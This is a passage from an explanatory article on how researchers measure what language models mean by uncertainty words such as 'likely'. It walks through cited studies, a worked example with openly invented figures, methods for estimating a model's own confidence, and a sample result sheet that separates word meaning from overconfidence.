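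The models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may have changed. Researchers can still test for it by adding statements that the model can correctly identify as true or false. Suppose a model puts "likely" at 80% for true statements and 64% for false ones. The average, 72%, is close to people's, but it is 8 points below the model's figure for true statements and 8 points above its figure for false ones.

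### When a model says "likely"

Ratings don't show which claims a model calls "likely". Duan and colleagues studied this by having models answer exam and trivia questions. They gave the models a list of uncertainty expressions and told them to use some in their answers, so the results may not show when models use these expressions without being told to.

The researchers then looked for the number that best fitted each expression, given which answers were right. If c is the average of the numbers for the expressions in an answer, the penalty is

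−log c if the answer is right

−log(1 − c) if the answer is wrong

If "likely" is the only expression in n answers and k of them are right, the total penalty is lowest when c = k/n, the share of right answers. The method also pulls the numbers for similar expressions slightly towards one another, but it mainly measures how accurate the model is when it uses each expression.

For GPT-4o on science questions, the number for "likely" was 0%, compared with 65.5% for people. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on medical questions, it was 99.7% for "likely" but 0.8% for "highly likely". Duan and colleagues conclude that models and people attach substantially different levels of confidence to these words. But GPT-3.5-Turbo almost certainly doesn't mean "nearly impossible" by "highly likely". Some expressions probably appeared in only a few answers. Eight of GPT-4o's expressions, including "very likely" and "because",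 had the same value, 35.5%, which would be a strange coincidence if each value came from many answers.

Better data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a model's accuracy also depends on how hard the questions are. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) measured the accuracy of answers containing each expression and found that it changed significantly between sets of questions, along with the model's overall accuracy. A model could get fewer of its "likely" answers right on a harder exam without changing what it means by "likely".

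The expressions did carry some information about which answers were right. When Duan and colleagues used the human percentages to predict this, their predictions were better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics.

People and models can also disagree about how probable something is even when they use the same scale of words. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, February 2026) compared their judgments of 210 everyday inferences, such as whether the crops perished after a drought. Between 25 and 30 people rated each inference from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models rated each one 30 times. The people and models all received the same guide, in which "somewhat likely" covered 51 to 65, "likely" 66 to 84 and "highly likely" 85 to 94.

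Models mostly agreed with people about inferences that people considered very probable or very improbable. They differed more over the ones in between, because models rarely gave numbers near the middle of the scale. A second group of people reproduced the first group's answers without this difficulty. Suppose that people rate an inference at 60 and a model rates it at 88. According to the guide, people should call it "somewhat likely" and the model should call it "highly likely". Someone who compared only the words might think that people and the model mean different things by them, when they disagree about how probable the inference is.

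### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. People rate "likely" as a 70% probability, and a model rates it as 72%, so their ratings agree closely. A researcher then checks 200 claims that the model has called "likely" and finds that 110 (55%) are true. If the claims are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 62%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 55% and 72%.

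This doesn't yet show that the model means something different by "likely". It may sincerely estimate that these claims are about 70% probable and be wrong about that. As in Davidson's example of the yawl, the measurer has to separate what the speaker believes from what the word means. She therefore needs a separate estimate of the probability that the model itself gives to each claim. She can then divide the gap into two parts:

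rating − share true = (rating − own probability) + (own probability − share true)

The first part shows how far the model's use of the word departs from its rating, and the second shows how overconfident it is. The total is always 17 points here, but it can divide in different ways:

| Model's own probability, on average | Departure from its rating | Overconfidence | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
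| 71% | 1 point | 16 points | The model means what people mean by "likely" but is overconfident |
| 63% | 9 points | 8 points | Both problems contribute |
| 55% | 17 points | 0 points | The model uses "likely" for weaker claims than its rating implies |

Duan and colleagues' method would give "likely" about 55% in all three rows, because it uses only the share of true claims.

The average can hide inconsistent use of the word. If the model assigns a probability of 95% to half of the claims and 47% to the rest, the average is still 71%, but the model doesn't use "likely" for claims to which it assigns about 70%. The measurer should also look at the individual estimates.

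The measurer also needs to know how people use the word. Someone who says "likely" means 70% may still use it for anything he considers more probable than not. If he puts most of his claims only slightly above 50%, the ones he calls "likely" will average close to 55%, like the model's in the last row. To allow for this, she can compare how often people and the model use the word for claims they consider equally probable. For instance, if people use "likely" for 60% of the claims they put at around 55%, and the model uses it for 58% of the claims it puts at around 55%, they use the word similarly at that probability, even though both depart from their ratings.

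### Estimating the model's own probability

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence in several ways, and each can fail. The most direct is to ask the model for a number. The question should be asked in a new conversation and leave out the word "likely". Otherwise, the model may just convert the word into a percentage, and the number would be a second rating that automatically agrees with the first. Even without the word, the answer may be uninformative. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Tanneru and colleagues in which models' stated confidence was almost always near the maximum, whether their answers were right or wrong.

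The measurer can use the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible next words, if the developer makes them available. She asks the model whether the claim is true and records the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Since some models are biased towards "yes", she should also ask whether the claim is false. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 80% for the first question and 38% for the second. The second answer implies a 62% chance that the claim is true, so the two estimates average (80 + 62)/2 = 71%.

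This method is harder to apply to models that reason before answering. Kamath and colleagues point out that probabilities recorded before the reasoning don't reflect its results. Probabilities recorded afterwards may be close to 100% because the reasoning has already determined the answer.

For a closed model, the measurer can ask the original question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. If 14 of 20 answers name Lima as the capital of Peru, her estimate of the model's confidence in that claim is 70%. She has to count "Lima" and "It's Lima" as the same answer. The result also depends on how much randomness the model uses. With none, it would give the same answer every time, however weak its evidence. A model can also keep repeating a mistake, which would look like confidence.

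Two examples from Duan and colleagues show how far a model's stated confidence can differ from the consistency of its repeated answers. They asked DeepSeek-V3.1 how to bring on a sneeze. All five answers recommended looking into sunlight, but when the researchers asked for uncertainty expressions, the model wrote that it was "not completely confident". On a medical question, it wrote that it was "fairly confident" in a diagnosis and that the cause was "most likely" autoimmune, but only one of its five other answers gave that cause. The different instructions may have changed the model's answer as well as its wording, so these examples don't prove that it misuses the words.

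Researchers can also train a small program to estimate confidence from the model's activations, but they often train it to predict whether the model's answers are right. If it succeeds, its estimates for the 200 claims will average about 55%, because 55% of them are true. The measurer would then conclude that the model says "likely" when it is only about 55% confident, even if it is overconfident. She would make the same mistake if she adjusted any of the other estimates to match the model's accuracy. She can use the truth of the claims to measure overconfidence, but not to estimate the model's own probability.

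She should therefore use at least two methods. If they give 71% and 74%, both support the conclusion that the model is overconfident. If they give 71% and 56%, she can report the gap between rating and accuracy but not its cause.

A good estimate for one set of questions may not apply to another, because the internal confidence behind each expression varies between sets, according to *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026). Models ranked the expressions fairly consistently, but largely because they distinguished hedged answers from unhedged ones. "Likely" could, for example, go with an internal confidence of 71% in geography and 60% in medicine, so the measurer would have to test both subjects.

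### The result sheet

Here is what a careful measurer might write at the end. She asked 100 adults and one model the same general-knowledge questions and estimated the model's own probability in three ways. For a single word, the spread of human ratings takes the place of a noise ceiling. All of the numbers are invented:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Human baseline | Median rating of "likely": 70%, with the middle half of answers between 60% and 80%. Claims that people called "likely": 69% probable by their own separate estimates, and 64% true. |
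| Rating gap | The model's rating is 72%, which is 2 points above the human median. It ranges from 70% to 74% across five wordings, and is 3 points higher for statements the model knows to be true than for those it knows to be false. |
| Gap in use | Of 200 claims that the model called "likely", 110 were true (55%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 62%). That is 17 points below its rating. The corresponding gap for people is 6 points. |
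| Check separating belief from meaning | The model's own probability for the 200 claims averages 71% from yes-or-no probabilities, 74% from repeated answers and 68% from stated numbers. Most of the individual estimates are between 60% and 80%. No estimate was adjusted to match the model's accuracy. |
| Claim that remains | On general-knowledge questions in English, this model rates "likely" much as people do and uses it for claims that it considers about as probable as people consider theirs. It is overconfident about those claims, so readers should expect only about 11 in 20 to be true. Other subjects and other models need their own tests. |
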